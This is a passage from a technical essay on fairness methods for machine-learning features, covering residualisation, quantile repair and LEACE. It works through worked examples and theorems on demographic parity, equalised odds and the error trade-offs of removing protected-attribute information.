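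The methods give different results when the groups differ in spread, as in the test-score example. The table assumes equal numbers of women and men and bell-shaped distributions. Residualisation here keeps the overall mean, as it does in Fairlearn.

| | Original | Residualised | Quantile repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who scored 750 | 750 | 675 | 625 |
| Man who scored 500 | 500 | 575 | 625 |
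| Women's mean (standard deviation) | 550 (100) | 475 (100) | 475 (75) |
| Men's mean (standard deviation) | 400 (50) | 475 (50) | 475 (75) |
| Women above 625 | 22.7% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Men above 625 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Although the residualised score has no correlation with sex, an employer who accepts only scores above 625 would select about fifty times as large a share of women as of men. With a cut-off of 400, 93% of men would pass but only 77% of women. After the quantile repair, equal shares of men and women pass at every cut-off.

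Komiyama and Shimao's rescaling of the residuals would fix this example, because two normal distributions with the same mean and variance are identical. Rescaling would not be enough if the distributions had different shapes, for instance if one group's incomes were roughly symmetrical and the other's had a long tail of high earners. The quantile method handles this case too, because it matches the groups at every rank.

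The methods also differ in how they handle several protected attributes at once. Linear residualisation with one column for sex and another for age can leave a gap for older women, as in the earlier example. Feldman and colleagues use the joint groups, so older women form their own group and their distribution comes to match the others, but each added attribute makes the groups smaller. A numerical attribute such as age is harder for the quantile method than for a regression, which can use the exact age, because the quantile method needs groups in which to rank people. Adler and colleagues sort the values into bins and treat each bin as a group, so differences within a bin remain.

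### Limits of the design

The repair needs enough people in every group. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, point out that ranks within a very small group are a poor estimate of the true distribution. A small group also makes the other groups' data coarser when its size sets the number of buckets. If one group has 20 members and another has 10,000, the larger group is split into 20 buckets of 500 people, and full repair gives everyone in a bucket the same value.

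The feature's values must also have an order, because the method uses ranks. Feldman and colleagues deleted all unordered categories before their experiments. In the Adult dataset, these include occupation, marital status and a relationship column whose values, such as "Husband" and "Wife", are a very strong proxy for sex. A fall in disparity on such data could therefore be due partly to the deletions, so a fair test would compare the repaired features with the same features before repair.

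Yes/no features have an order but only two values. The repair gives everyone with a "yes" one value and everyone with a "no" another, so it leaves the feature's correlation with the protected attribute essentially unchanged, as Johndrow and Lum observe. If 60% of one group and 20% of another own a home, those shares will be the same afterwards. Counts with many zeros, such as previous arrests, have a milder form of this problem because the method cannot separate people with the same value.

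Adler and colleagues extended the repair to unordered categories by reassigning some people to different ones. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another live in a certain district. To bring both groups to the median of 40%, the procedure reassigns a third of the first group's residents to other districts and moves people from the second group in. It changes as few records as possible, but the choice of whose record to change is arbitrary. That matters little for Adler and colleagues' purpose of measuring how much an existing model relies on a feature. It matters more if a lender uses the repaired data, because an applicant could be judged on an address that was changed at random.

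Finally, the method repairs one feature at a time. The proof that a repaired feature no longer reveals the protected attribute covers each feature alone, so combinations of repaired features may still reveal it. Adler and colleagues, who include several of the method's inventors, acknowledge that working feature by feature cannot guarantee complete removal.

Johndrow and Lum solve this by adjusting the features in sequence. They adjust the first for race, the second for race and the adjusted first feature, and so on, so each step also removes racial differences in how the features are related. They estimate the distributions with statistical models instead of raw ranks, which lets them include yes/no features and small groups.

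del Barrio and colleagues move all the features at once towards a barycentre, a kind of average of the groups' joint distributions. With several features there is no single ranking to follow, so they match people across groups in the way that minimises the total squared distance. When the groups differ in size, the matching cannot be one to one. To make the repaired distributions exactly equal, they split each person into several weighted copies, one for each match. Computing barycentres for many features is difficult, and researchers are still developing better methods, such as the one in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026).

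## What zero correlation guarantees and what it leaves behind

Linear residualisation makes every feature uncorrelated with the protected attribute. Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relationship between two quantities. When the attribute divides people into groups, zero correlation means only that the groups have the same average. Independence is much stronger. A feature is independent of sex if knowing a person's value for it gives no information about their sex, so each value must be equally common among women and men.

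Johndrow and Lum show that if the features taken together are independent of the attribute, any model that uses only those features will have the same distribution of predictions in every group. Zero correlation guarantees less, and what it guarantees depends on the kind of model.

### The proof for linear regression

Let S be the centred table of protected attributes, X the other features and U = X − SB the residuals, with B = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX. Then

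SᵀU = SᵀX − SᵀS(SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX

= SᵀX − SᵀX = 0

Each entry of SᵀU, divided by the number of people, is the covariance between one protected attribute and one adjusted feature. Because SᵀU = 0, all of these covariances are exactly zero in the training data. A linear regression's predictions are a weighted sum of the adjusted features, so they also have zero covariance with each protected attribute, and every group gets the same mean prediction. This holds for any weights, including those from retraining on a different outcome.

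For new applicants the result is only approximate, because the designer has to estimate the group means from a sample. In the earlier test-score example, women's scores had a standard deviation of 100 and men's of 50, and the means were 150 points apart. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the training data, the estimate of that difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the average adjusted scores of new female and male applicants will typically differ by a few points. With 50 of each, the standard error is about 16 points. Komiyama and Shimao expect the error to be inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, which matches these figures.

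The proof does not extend to logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Suppose everyone in one group has a weighted sum of −2, while half of the other group has −4 and half has 0. Both groups average −2, but their average predicted probabilities are 12% and 26%. The curve is much steeper near 0 than near −4, so the people at 0 raise their group's average by more than the people at −4 lower it.

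### Komiyama and Shimao's two theorems

Komiyama and Shimao prove one theorem about independence and another about covariance. The theorem about independence assumes that the features follow

x = sB + η

where η is random noise that is independent of the protected attribute s. With enough training data, the residuals then converge to η, so they are independent of s as well. Any model trained on them, however flexible, will make predictions that are independent of the attribute, provided that any explanatory features the designer left unadjusted are also independent of it.

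For a binary attribute, the group means are always a linear function of s, so the assumption only restricts the noise. The groups' feature distributions must have the same shape, including the same relationships between features, and can differ only in their means.

The theorem about covariance does not need this assumption. It requires little more than finite variances and protected attributes that do not duplicate one another, but it shows only that the covariance between the residuals and the attribute converges to zero. Komiyama and Shimao point out that this is enough for a regression but may not be enough for a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a cut-off.

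Real data often violate the stronger assumption. In Adult, most women are in the youngest age category but most men are not, so subtracting each sex's mean age cannot give the two distributions the same shape. Komiyama and Shimao drew their synthetic data from a multivariate normal distribution, in which uncorrelated variables are always independent, so their simulations could not reveal the problems described below.

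### Equal averages with unequal spread

Subtracting group means leaves differences in spread, as the test-score example showed. The table gives the selection rates in that example at five cut-offs, assuming bell-shaped scores. A cut-off 100 points above the common mean is one standard deviation above it for women but two for men, so men's selection rate is 0.14 times women's, although the correlation between score and sex is exactly zero.

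| Cut-off | Women selected | Men selected | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points below the mean | 84.1% | 97.7% | 0.86 |
| 50 points below | 69.1% | 84.1% | 0.82 |
| At the mean | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 50 points above | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.51 |
| 100 points above | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 |

Cut-offs below the mean select men at a higher rate, because men's scores are less spread out, and cut-offs above the mean select women at a higher rate. In the table, the lower cut-offs pass the 80% rule but the higher ones fail it badly, so a designer who checks the adjusted scores at one cut-off learns little about the others.

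Groups with equal mean scores are selected at equal rates if each person's score is their probability of selection, so that a score of 0.7 gives a 70% chance. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022) notes that zero covariance between score and group is then equivalent to demographic parity. Employers and lenders generally use cut-offs instead, which makes zero covariance only a relaxed version of demographic parity. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a model can satisfy many such relaxations and still be "surprisingly unfair".

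The difference in spread also reveals a good deal about sex. A flexible model could guess that everyone more than 68 points from the mean, in either direction, is a woman. It would be wrong about 50% of the women and 17% of the men, a balanced error rate of 0.34. Residualisation has made sex harder to predict, since the best possible rule for the original scores has a rate of about 0.15, but the model still does better than random guessing, which has a rate of 0.5.

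### Features that reveal the group only in combination

The disparate-impact remover corrects differences in spread, but both methods adjust one feature at a time. Suppose two features can each be +1 or −1. In group A they are always equal, and in group B they are always opposite. Within each group, each feature is +1 for half of the people.

| | First feature | Second feature | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
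| Half of group A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Half of group A | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Half of group B | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Half of group B | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Two features can each have the same distribution in both groups even though their product identifies everyone's group. Linear residualisation then subtracts zero from each feature, and quantile repair has no difference to correct, so both methods leave the group information in place.

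Linear classifiers are affected too, not only flexible models that can multiply features. As the last column shows, an employer who uses a linear classifier that adds up the two features and selects everyone with a total above 1 will select half of group A and nobody from group B, giving a selection-rate ratio of zero.

A milder version seems likely in real data, because features are often related differently in different groups. Suppose two bell-shaped features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, have a correlation of 0.6 in group A and −0.6 in group B. Their sum has a variance of 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 in group A and 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 in group B, so its standard deviation is twice as large in group A. Even after quantile repair, a cut-off one group A standard deviation above the mean of the sum selects 15.9% of group A and 2.3% of group B, the same rates as in the test-score example.

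Johndrow and Lum simulated a case like this with 10,000 people in two groups. The data had two features, a measurement and a count, and the count rose much more steeply with the measurement in one group than in the other. They adjusted each feature separately to make it independent of group membership, then fitted a linear regression. The predictions for one group still had a much longer upper tail. When they instead adjusted the count for both group membership and the adjusted measurement, the two groups' predictions had nearly identical distributions. They also note that feature-by-feature repair worked well in the examples Feldman and colleagues published, so the size of this problem varies between data sets.

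### Attributes that are missing, wrong or entered separately

Both theorems assume the protected attribute has already been chosen. If the designer adjusts for sex alone, differences by race remain, except to the extent that race and sex are correlated in the data.

Errors in the recorded attribute leave part of the gap in place. Suppose two groups are the same size, their means on a feature differ by δ, and the records put a random share e of each group in the wrong one. The recorded groups then differ by only (1 − 2e)δ, and this is the amount that the procedure removes between them. But a share e of each true group also gets the adjustment meant for the other group. The gap between the true groups therefore falls by (1 − 2e)²δ, which leaves

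4e(1 − e)δ

If 5% of records are wrong, 19% of the gap remains. If 10% are wrong, 36% remains, or 54 of the 150 points in the test-score example. An auditor who relies on the same records will find no gap. Errors are a particular concern when a designer infers race or sex from other data, as in Lin and Booth's method, because such estimates can easily be wrong more than 10% of the time.

Entering each attribute as a separate column can also leave gaps at their intersections, as in the earlier example of sex and age. Suppose Black women and white men average 60 on some feature, Black men and white women average 40, and the four groups are equally large. Both races average 50, and so do both sexes, so the adjustment leaves the 20-point differences unchanged. More generally, with four equal groups, let D be the women's average minus the men's among Black people, minus the same difference among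 white people (here 20 − (−20) = 40). After the adjustment, the averages for Black women and white men still differ from those of the other two groups by D/2. The adjustment equalises all four means only when the gap between the sexes is the same for both races.

Adding a column for the combination of race and sex would equalise the means of all four groups, but leave any differences in spread and in the relationships between features.

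### How the adjustment can add information

Subtracting group means can make group membership easier to detect than it was before. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B own a home, with ownership coded as 1 and its absence as 0. After the subtraction, the feature has these values:

| | Owns a home | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Group B | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Each of the four values occurs in only one group. The original column could predict group membership with a balanced error rate of 0.3 at best. The adjusted column predicts group membership perfectly, even though its correlation with group membership is zero. A decision tree can separate the values with only a few cut-offs.

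Features recorded in whole numbers have the same weakness. If women average 36.1 working hours and men 42.4, every woman's adjusted hours are 0.1 below a whole number and every man's are 0.4 below one.

*Oracle LEACE*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, derives the same formula as linear residualisation and calls it an oracle method because it requires everyone's true group. In preliminary experiments, deep neural networks trained from scratch on the adjusted data were often better at extracting the erased attribute than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on such data. It considers the method more suitable for a network that is already trained, since that network cannot learn to use the remaining traces of the attribute.

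This is a strong reason not to treat residualised features as safe for every model. He, Burghardt and Lerman recommend theirs for any model, but their proof that predictions are uncorrelated with the protected attribute covers only linear regression. If group membership helps to predict the outcome, a flexible model can lower its training error by recovering group membership from the features, and here the adjustment has made that easier.

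More thorough adjustments can have the same side effect if they treat each group differently. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) introduces QLEACE, which removes everything that a quadratic model could use to predict the group, including differences in variance and in the correlations between features. Because QLEACE applies a different transformation to each group, a sufficiently expressive network may be able to detect which transformation each record went through. An alternative in the same paper applies one transformation to every record, which avoids the problem but removes only some of the quadratic information.

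### Linear guardedness

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) define exactly when the adjusted features do not help a linear model predict the protected attribute. Features linearly guard an attribute if, whichever convex loss is used, no linear predictor of it has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores the features. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and the usual ones for fitting linear models, squared error and the log loss of logistic regression, are convex.

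Features linearly guard an attribute exactly when every group has the same mean on every feature, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the features and the attribute. Linear residualisation therefore achieves linear guardedness in the training data.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss from giving everyone in the group the group's average prediction. If the groups have the same feature means, a linear predictor has the same average prediction in every group, so its loss is no lower than that of a constant prediction equal to this average. For the other direction, if the groups' means differ on some feature, giving that feature a small weight of the right sign reduces the log loss, so the constant prediction was not the best available.

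The restriction to convex losses is important because accuracy is not a convex loss. In the example with values of +1 and −1, all the group means are zero, so the features linearly guard group membership. Even so, the rule "group A if the sum is above 1" classifies 75% of people correctly, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write in their abstract that it prevents "all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". This holds for linear models trained by minimising a convex loss, but not for some weighted sums with well-chosen cut-offs. Their claim that every linear classifier has statistical parity needs a similar qualification, because the proof compares mean scores, not selection rates.

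He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic regression fitted to the same data as the adjustment will always fail to predict the protected attribute, because the theorem guarantees it. This failure is not evidence about new people, so an auditor needs to test on data not used for the adjustment.

Even where the attribute is hidden from linear predictors, a model's decisions may reveal it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that yes/no decisions by a linear model cannot reveal it under certain assumptions. Their theorem defines guardedness by predictions made with a cut-off. This condition is stricter than equal group means, and the +1 and −1 example does not meet it. The result does not hold when there are more than two possible decisions. Suppose a firm uses those two features to assign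 applicants to four jobs, one for each combination of values. A standard multi-class linear model can learn this assignment. Group A would then fill two of the jobs and group B the other two, so anyone who knew an applicant's job would know their group.

### LEACE

Linear residualisation requires the protected attribute of every new applicant. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, requires it only when the designer fits the method. It then applies one formula to everybody:

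r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

μ is the vector of feature means. The matrix W "whitens" the features, rotating and rescaling them until they are uncorrelated with each other and each has a variance of 1. Q picks out the directions in which the whitened features covary with the protected attribute. For a binary attribute there is at most one such direction. W⁻¹ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of each person's features that Q picks out and leaves the rest.

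LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine map (weighted sums of the features plus a constant) that achieves linear guardedness. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with a feature x₁ and an attribute z that are independent and each equal to +1 or −1, and a second feature x₂ = x₁ + z. Setting x₂ to zero would remove the attribute with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces x₂ with x₁, the part of x₂ that is independent of z, with a mean squared change of 1.

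A single feature has no such partner. Any affine function ax + b has covariance a·Cov(x, s) with the attribute, so if x and s are correlated, the covariance is zero only when a is zero. LEACE therefore replaces the feature with its mean. The employer in the earlier example, who predicts ratings from experience alone, would give everyone the same prediction, which adds more error than residualisation does (58.25 against 42.25).

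The loss is smaller with many features. Belrose and colleagues designed LEACE for the internal representations of language models, which consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers. When they erased information about 18 parts of speech from one model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of an older method removed 360 and still did not erase the information completely.

Applying the same map to everyone also means that applicants with identical features get identical predictions, which is not true of residualisation. It also prevents LEACE from adding information about the group, because the output depends only on the original features. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* extends the approach from affine maps to any function of the features.

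However, LEACE does not remove group differences in the spread of features or in the relationships between them. *MANCE* (2026) observes that a nonlinear model can recover the erased attribute from directions in which the groups' variances differ, and proposes further steps to remove those directions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) aims to prevent nonlinear models in general from recovering the attribute. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical method could do this without damaging the data, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods as limited.

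### Differences among people with the same outcome

Equal group means do not imply equal means among people with the same outcome. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on predicting people's professions from short biographies, which the language model BERT had converted into lists of numbers. After the erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. The typical difference between women's and men's true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the altered data, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the difference rose to 0.158, about 80% of its original value.

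Some difference of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ. In the earlier hiring example, supervisors rated 60% of group A and 40% of group B as good workers. Suppose an adjusted feature averaged g among good workers and p among poor ones, whichever group they belonged to. The group means would be 0.6g + 0.4p and 0.4g + 0.6p, which are equal only if g = p. The feature would then have the same average for good and poor workers, and a linear model could not use it to tell them apart. So a feature with equal group means that is still useful to a linear model must have different group means among the good workers, the poor workers or both. He, Li and colleagues prove the general version of this result.

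They also measured the effect using 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs and four image models. In all four models, the sensitive attribute remained detectable after LEACE among people with the same value of the attribute being predicted. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Across all patients, an attacker with the altered data did worse at identifying tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

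Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the group means separately for each outcome. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the predictive performance that linear models had lost with LEACE. But it does not equalise the overall group means, so where base rates differ, a linear regression that uses the altered features will again have a demographic parity gap.

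## What complete removal would cost

Linear residualisation and the disparate-impact remover both leave some information about the protected attribute in the features. If a better method removed all of it, making the features independent of group membership, every model that used only those features would satisfy demographic parity. But if the groups have different base rates, no such model could reduce its error rate below a certain level above zero, and any model whose predictions are informative about the outcome would have an equalised odds gap.

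### Why parity follows

If the features are independent of the protected attribute, each combination of feature values is equally common in every group. A model that uses only these features gives the same score to everyone with the same combination. Each score is therefore equally common in every group, and a single cut-off selects the same share of each. This holds for neural networks as well as linear models.

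Parity at one cut-off only requires the same share of each group to score above it, so a designer who wants equal selection rates doesn't need features that are independent of the protected attribute.

### The minimum number of errors

Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have the outcome that a model predicts, and the model selects a share q of each group. If q is below 30%, the model must miss some people in group A who have the outcome. If q is above 10%, it must select some people in group B who don't. Each group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its selection rate, so

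error in A + error in B ≥ |0.30 − q| + |q − 0.10| ≥ 0.20

| Share selected in both groups | Minimum error in A | Minimum error in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general rule that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half that difference. If a demographic parity gap remains, the minimum sum falls by the size of the gap. In the example, a gap of 5 percentage points would lower it from 20 points to 15.

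Overall accuracy can hide this loss when one group is small. If group B makes up a tenth of the population, a model that selects 30% of both groups could have an overall error rate of only 2%, with every mistake in group B. Selecting 10% of both would put every mistake in group A and raise the overall error rate to 18%. A designer who looks only at overall accuracy will prefer to select 30%.

The rule sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, not for the increase in error, so it may understate or overstate how much parity raises error in practice. On Adult, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the favourable outcome, the minimum sum is 0.197. Zhao and Gordon trained an ordinary neural network whose error rates for men and women already added up to 0.275. They then added an adversary, a second network that tries to predict sex from the first network's internal features,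 and penalised the first network when the adversary succeeded. With a fairly strong penalty, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while the overall error rate rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as large reduced the gap only to 0.028 but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

They also prove that removal can bring the groups' error rates closer together. In the ideal case, the labels contain no noise and the same decision rule is best for both groups. This case cannot arise when base rates differ, because a single rule that produces all the labels from inputs with the same distribution in both groups must produce equal base rates. In the Adult experiment, the difference between the groups' error rates hardly changed, from 0.115 without the adversary to 0.112 with the strongest penalty.

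### Equalised odds and calibration

Suppose a model satisfies equalised odds, so that in each group it selects a share t of people with the outcome and a share f of people without it. In the example, the selection rates would be 0.3t + 0.7f in group A and 0.1t + 0.9f in group B. They differ by 0.2(t − f), which is zero only if t = f. In that case the model would select people with and without the outcome at the same rate, so its predictions would be useless.

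An informative model that satisfies parity must therefore have an equalised odds gap. Suppose it selects 60% of the people in group B who have the outcome and 10% of those who don't, for a total of 15% of the group. To select 15% of group A as well, it has to use lower rates there, such as 50% and 0%. At least one of the two rates must differ between the groups by 0.10 or more, which is the difference in base rates (0.2) multiplied by the difference between group B's two rates (0.5). This minimum gap is larger for more informative models.

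Calibration by group means that, in each group, 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. A group's average score then equals its base rate. When features are independent of the protected attribute, any model that uses only those features gives both groups the same average score, which cannot equal base rates of both 0.30 and 0.10. Calibration therefore fails for every such model, even one that gives everybody a score of 0.20.

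*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) derives both conflicts from known results. It extends the conflict with equalised odds to outcomes with more than two categories, where it doesn't always hold. For example, if two groups have the same share of healthy people but different shares of mild and severe cases, a model that only separates the healthy from the ill can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds and still be informative.

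Class-conditional invariance, unlike full independence, makes the features independent of group membership only among people with the same outcome. This guarantees equalised odds for the same reason that full independence guarantees parity. It doesn't guarantee parity or preserve calibration by group. Benger and Ligett note in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that equalised odds and calibration by group are incompatible except in trivial cases.

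Class-conditional invariance still holds when base rates change, as long as people with the same outcome keep the same distribution of features. Full independence does not, because if the outcome becomes more common in group B, more of its members will have the feature values that go with the outcome, and the features will reveal group membership again. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. Under full independence, the demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalised odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

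### Numerical predictions

A similar minimum error applies when the prediction is a number. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves that under demographic parity the two groups' mean absolute errors add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes. Their mean squared errors add up to at least half the square of that difference. Both results hold even if the original features predict the outcome perfectly, so this minimum error comes from the parity requirement.

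In the earlier example of the employer who predicts performance ratings from experience, the groups' average ratings were 25 and 12. Under parity, the two groups' mean absolute errors must add up to at least 13 points, and their mean squared errors to at least 13²/2 = 84.5, or 42.25 per group on average. Residualising experience added exactly 42.25 to the mean squared error.

That is the smallest possible increase in error if the distribution of experience has the same shape in both groups. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the smallest increase in mean squared error that parity requires when the model may use the protected attribute. The best predictor under parity works like the disparate-impact remover, but it acts on predictions instead of features and uses an average weighted by group size instead of a median. If the groups' original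 predictions differ only by a shift, this amounts to subtracting group means, as residualisation does.

When one group is small, weighting by group size shifts its predictions more than the majority's. If the group with the lower ratings made up 10% of the workforce, the smallest possible increase in error would be 15.2 instead of 42.25. But predictions for that group would be 11.7 points too high on average, while those for the majority would be 1.3 points too low.

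### An experiment with almost complete removal

Parikh and colleagues tested what happens when removal nearly succeeds. They used normalising flows, a kind of model that transforms data through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, one can calculate exactly how likely each output is, given a model of the original data. The method they adopted, from *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), trains the flows until their outputs have nearly the same distribution in every group. It then calculates a ceiling on the balanced accuracy with which anyone could identify a person's group:

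½ × (1 + total variation distance)

This ceiling is the counterpart of del Barrio and colleagues' minimum for the balanced error rate. One adversary's failure cannot establish such a ceiling, because a stronger adversary might succeed.

The experiment consisted of 1,800 runs on five tabular data sets: Adult, COMPAS, Communities and Crime, a Dutch census and Taiwanese credit records. The Dutch task is to predict which of 60,420 people have a high-level occupation, and the Taiwanese task is to predict which of 30,000 clients will default the following month. The runs varied the strength of the removal, the choice of features, the size of the network and the base rates.

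For the main results, the researchers widened the difference in base rates by discarding half of the people with the outcome from the group where it was rarer. This left base rates of 6% for women and 31% for men in the Adult data, and 20% and 62% in the Dutch data.

Ceccon and colleagues measured proxies using AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table's third column gives the AUROC for the outcome, and the fourth gives it for the best of several models at predicting the protected attribute.

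| Data set (attribute) | Training | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, attribute | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| | Full invariance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dutch census (sex) | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | Full invariance | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS (race) | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
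| | Full invariance | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

On Adult, full invariance cut the demographic parity gap to a tenth of its size, but it raised the equalised odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79. The Dutch results are more striking, because the ordinary model was close to equalised odds and the invariant model was far from it. On average, the invariant model's predicted probabilities were 22 percentage points too high for women and 22 points too low for men. With the original Dutch base rates, the equalised odds gap after removal was similar (0.27), so the discarded records do not explain the result.

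The equalised odds gap fell on COMPAS and in both of the study's chest X-ray tasks. This is consistent with the mathematics, which rules out a gap of zero but does not require the gap to grow. COMPAS features predict re-offending poorly, so the minimum gap is small, and the ordinary model's gap was well above it.

The cut-off also makes a large difference. The gaps in the table use the cut-off that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With a cut-off of 0.5, full invariance reduced the equalised odds gap on every data set except the Dutch one. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.06, but mainly because the invariant model selected very few people from either group. Of these data sets, only the Dutch one gives strong evidence that removal makes error rates more unequal at both cut-offs.

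Parity did not require losing this much accuracy. When Parikh and colleagues equalised only the distribution of the final score on the Dutch data, the demographic parity gap was just as small and the AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.71 when they equalised the distribution of all the features. Removing information from every feature lowers accuracy more because it also removes information that a particular model might never have used to separate the groups.

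Class-conditional invariance appears to do better on equalised odds. On Adult, the paper reports an average gap of 0.08, with an AUROC of 0.86. However, the gaps in its run-by-run results are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, which cannot average 0.08, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

These runs tested complete removal, and none used linear residualisation. Residualisation doesn't remove all the information, so its effects on accuracy and equalised odds could be smaller or different. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removal because those studies' methods left much of the information in place. On the Dutch data, weak removal did leave the equalised odds gap at about its original level.

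### Real differences and biased records

Parikh and colleagues conclude that complete removal is not a desirable goal. They argue that a model is not shown to be unfair just because its features predict group membership, since features relevant to the task may differ between groups. Breast cancer, for example, is far rarer in men than in women. A model whose features were independent of sex would have to predict the same distribution of risk for both, so it would either alarm many healthy men or miss many women with the disease.

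But the errors described so far are disagreements with the recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Suppose that 30% of both groups in the first example are good workers, but the records show only 10% in group B. Measured against the records, a model that selected exactly the good workers would have an error rate of 20% in group B, which is the minimum that the theorem requires. The theorem gives the same minimum whether the records are right or wrong, so it cannot show that parity makes a model worse at predicting the true outcome.

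Feldman and colleagues apply this reasoning to the scores of 118 firefighters in a promotion exam. They use the pass mark to decide who deserved promotion, but caution that the exam may not measure a firefighter's ability perfectly, so a model whose predictions differ from the exam results isn't necessarily wrong. Chzhen and colleagues make a similar point about a model that predicts market salaries, which may be discriminatory.

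This is a good reason to distrust accuracy as a measure, but it doesn't by itself justify enforcing parity. If the true share of good workers in group B were 20%, the records would be biased, but equal selection rates would still be wrong. Parity is accurate only if the true base rates are equal.

A harder case is when the records are accurate but the conditions behind them were unfair. The Dutch census may correctly record that 63% of men and 33% of women had high-level occupations. But if employers had kept women out of such jobs, the figures would still be a poor guide to who could do them. If unequal schooling has left one group with fewer of the skills a job requires, removing that difference from the features makes predictions of who can do the job less accurate. Whether to accept that loss of accuracy or leave the features unadjusted is a moral question.

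The most useful evidence for detecting biased measurement is a second measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on the people or process under suspicion. An employer could compare supervisors' ratings with records of output, or with ratings by assessors who don't know which group a worker belongs to. If workers in group B produce more than workers in group A with the same rating, the ratings probably understate group B's performance. The same comparison can test a feature. If firefighters with the same exam score later perform equally well in both groups, the exam probably measures the same thing in each.

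When a score contains random error, people from the group with the higher average tend to do better than others with the same score, even if the score is unbiased, because their low scores are more often due to bad luck. So if the lower-scoring group does better at the same score, there is strong evidence of bias against it, but if it does worse, there isn't strong evidence of bias in its favour.

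Outcomes are often available only for people who were selected. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It could find out by approving a random sample of applicants below the cut-off, at the risk of some losses. In *Griggs*, the white employees hired before the diploma requirement provided similar evidence about how people without diplomas performed.

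## Experiments with linear models

Linear residualisation gives every group the same mean prediction from a linear regression, but it doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, so experiments are needed to show how close those rates come in practice. The main tests with linear models date from 2014 to 2021. In most of them, disparities fell a lot and accuracy fell only a little, although some of the figures look less impressive given the baselines and measures used.

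### Komiyama and Shimao's classifiers

Komiyama and Shimao trained a ridge classifier, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and a 1991 survey of US law students. The law school task is to predict which of 20,798 students passed their first bar exam. The table compares an ordinary linear model with one trained on the adjusted features.

| Data set | Protected attribute | Selection-rate ratio, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
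|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.30 | 0.83 | 84% | 82% |
| German Credit | Age (over 25 or not) | 0.47 | 0.81 | 73% | 73% |
| COMPAS | Sex | 0.59 | 0.92 | 73% | 73% |
| COMPAS without its best predictors | Sex | 0.19 | 0.93 | 65% | 65% |
| Law school | Race (Black or not) | 0.21 | 0.86 | 75% | 73% |

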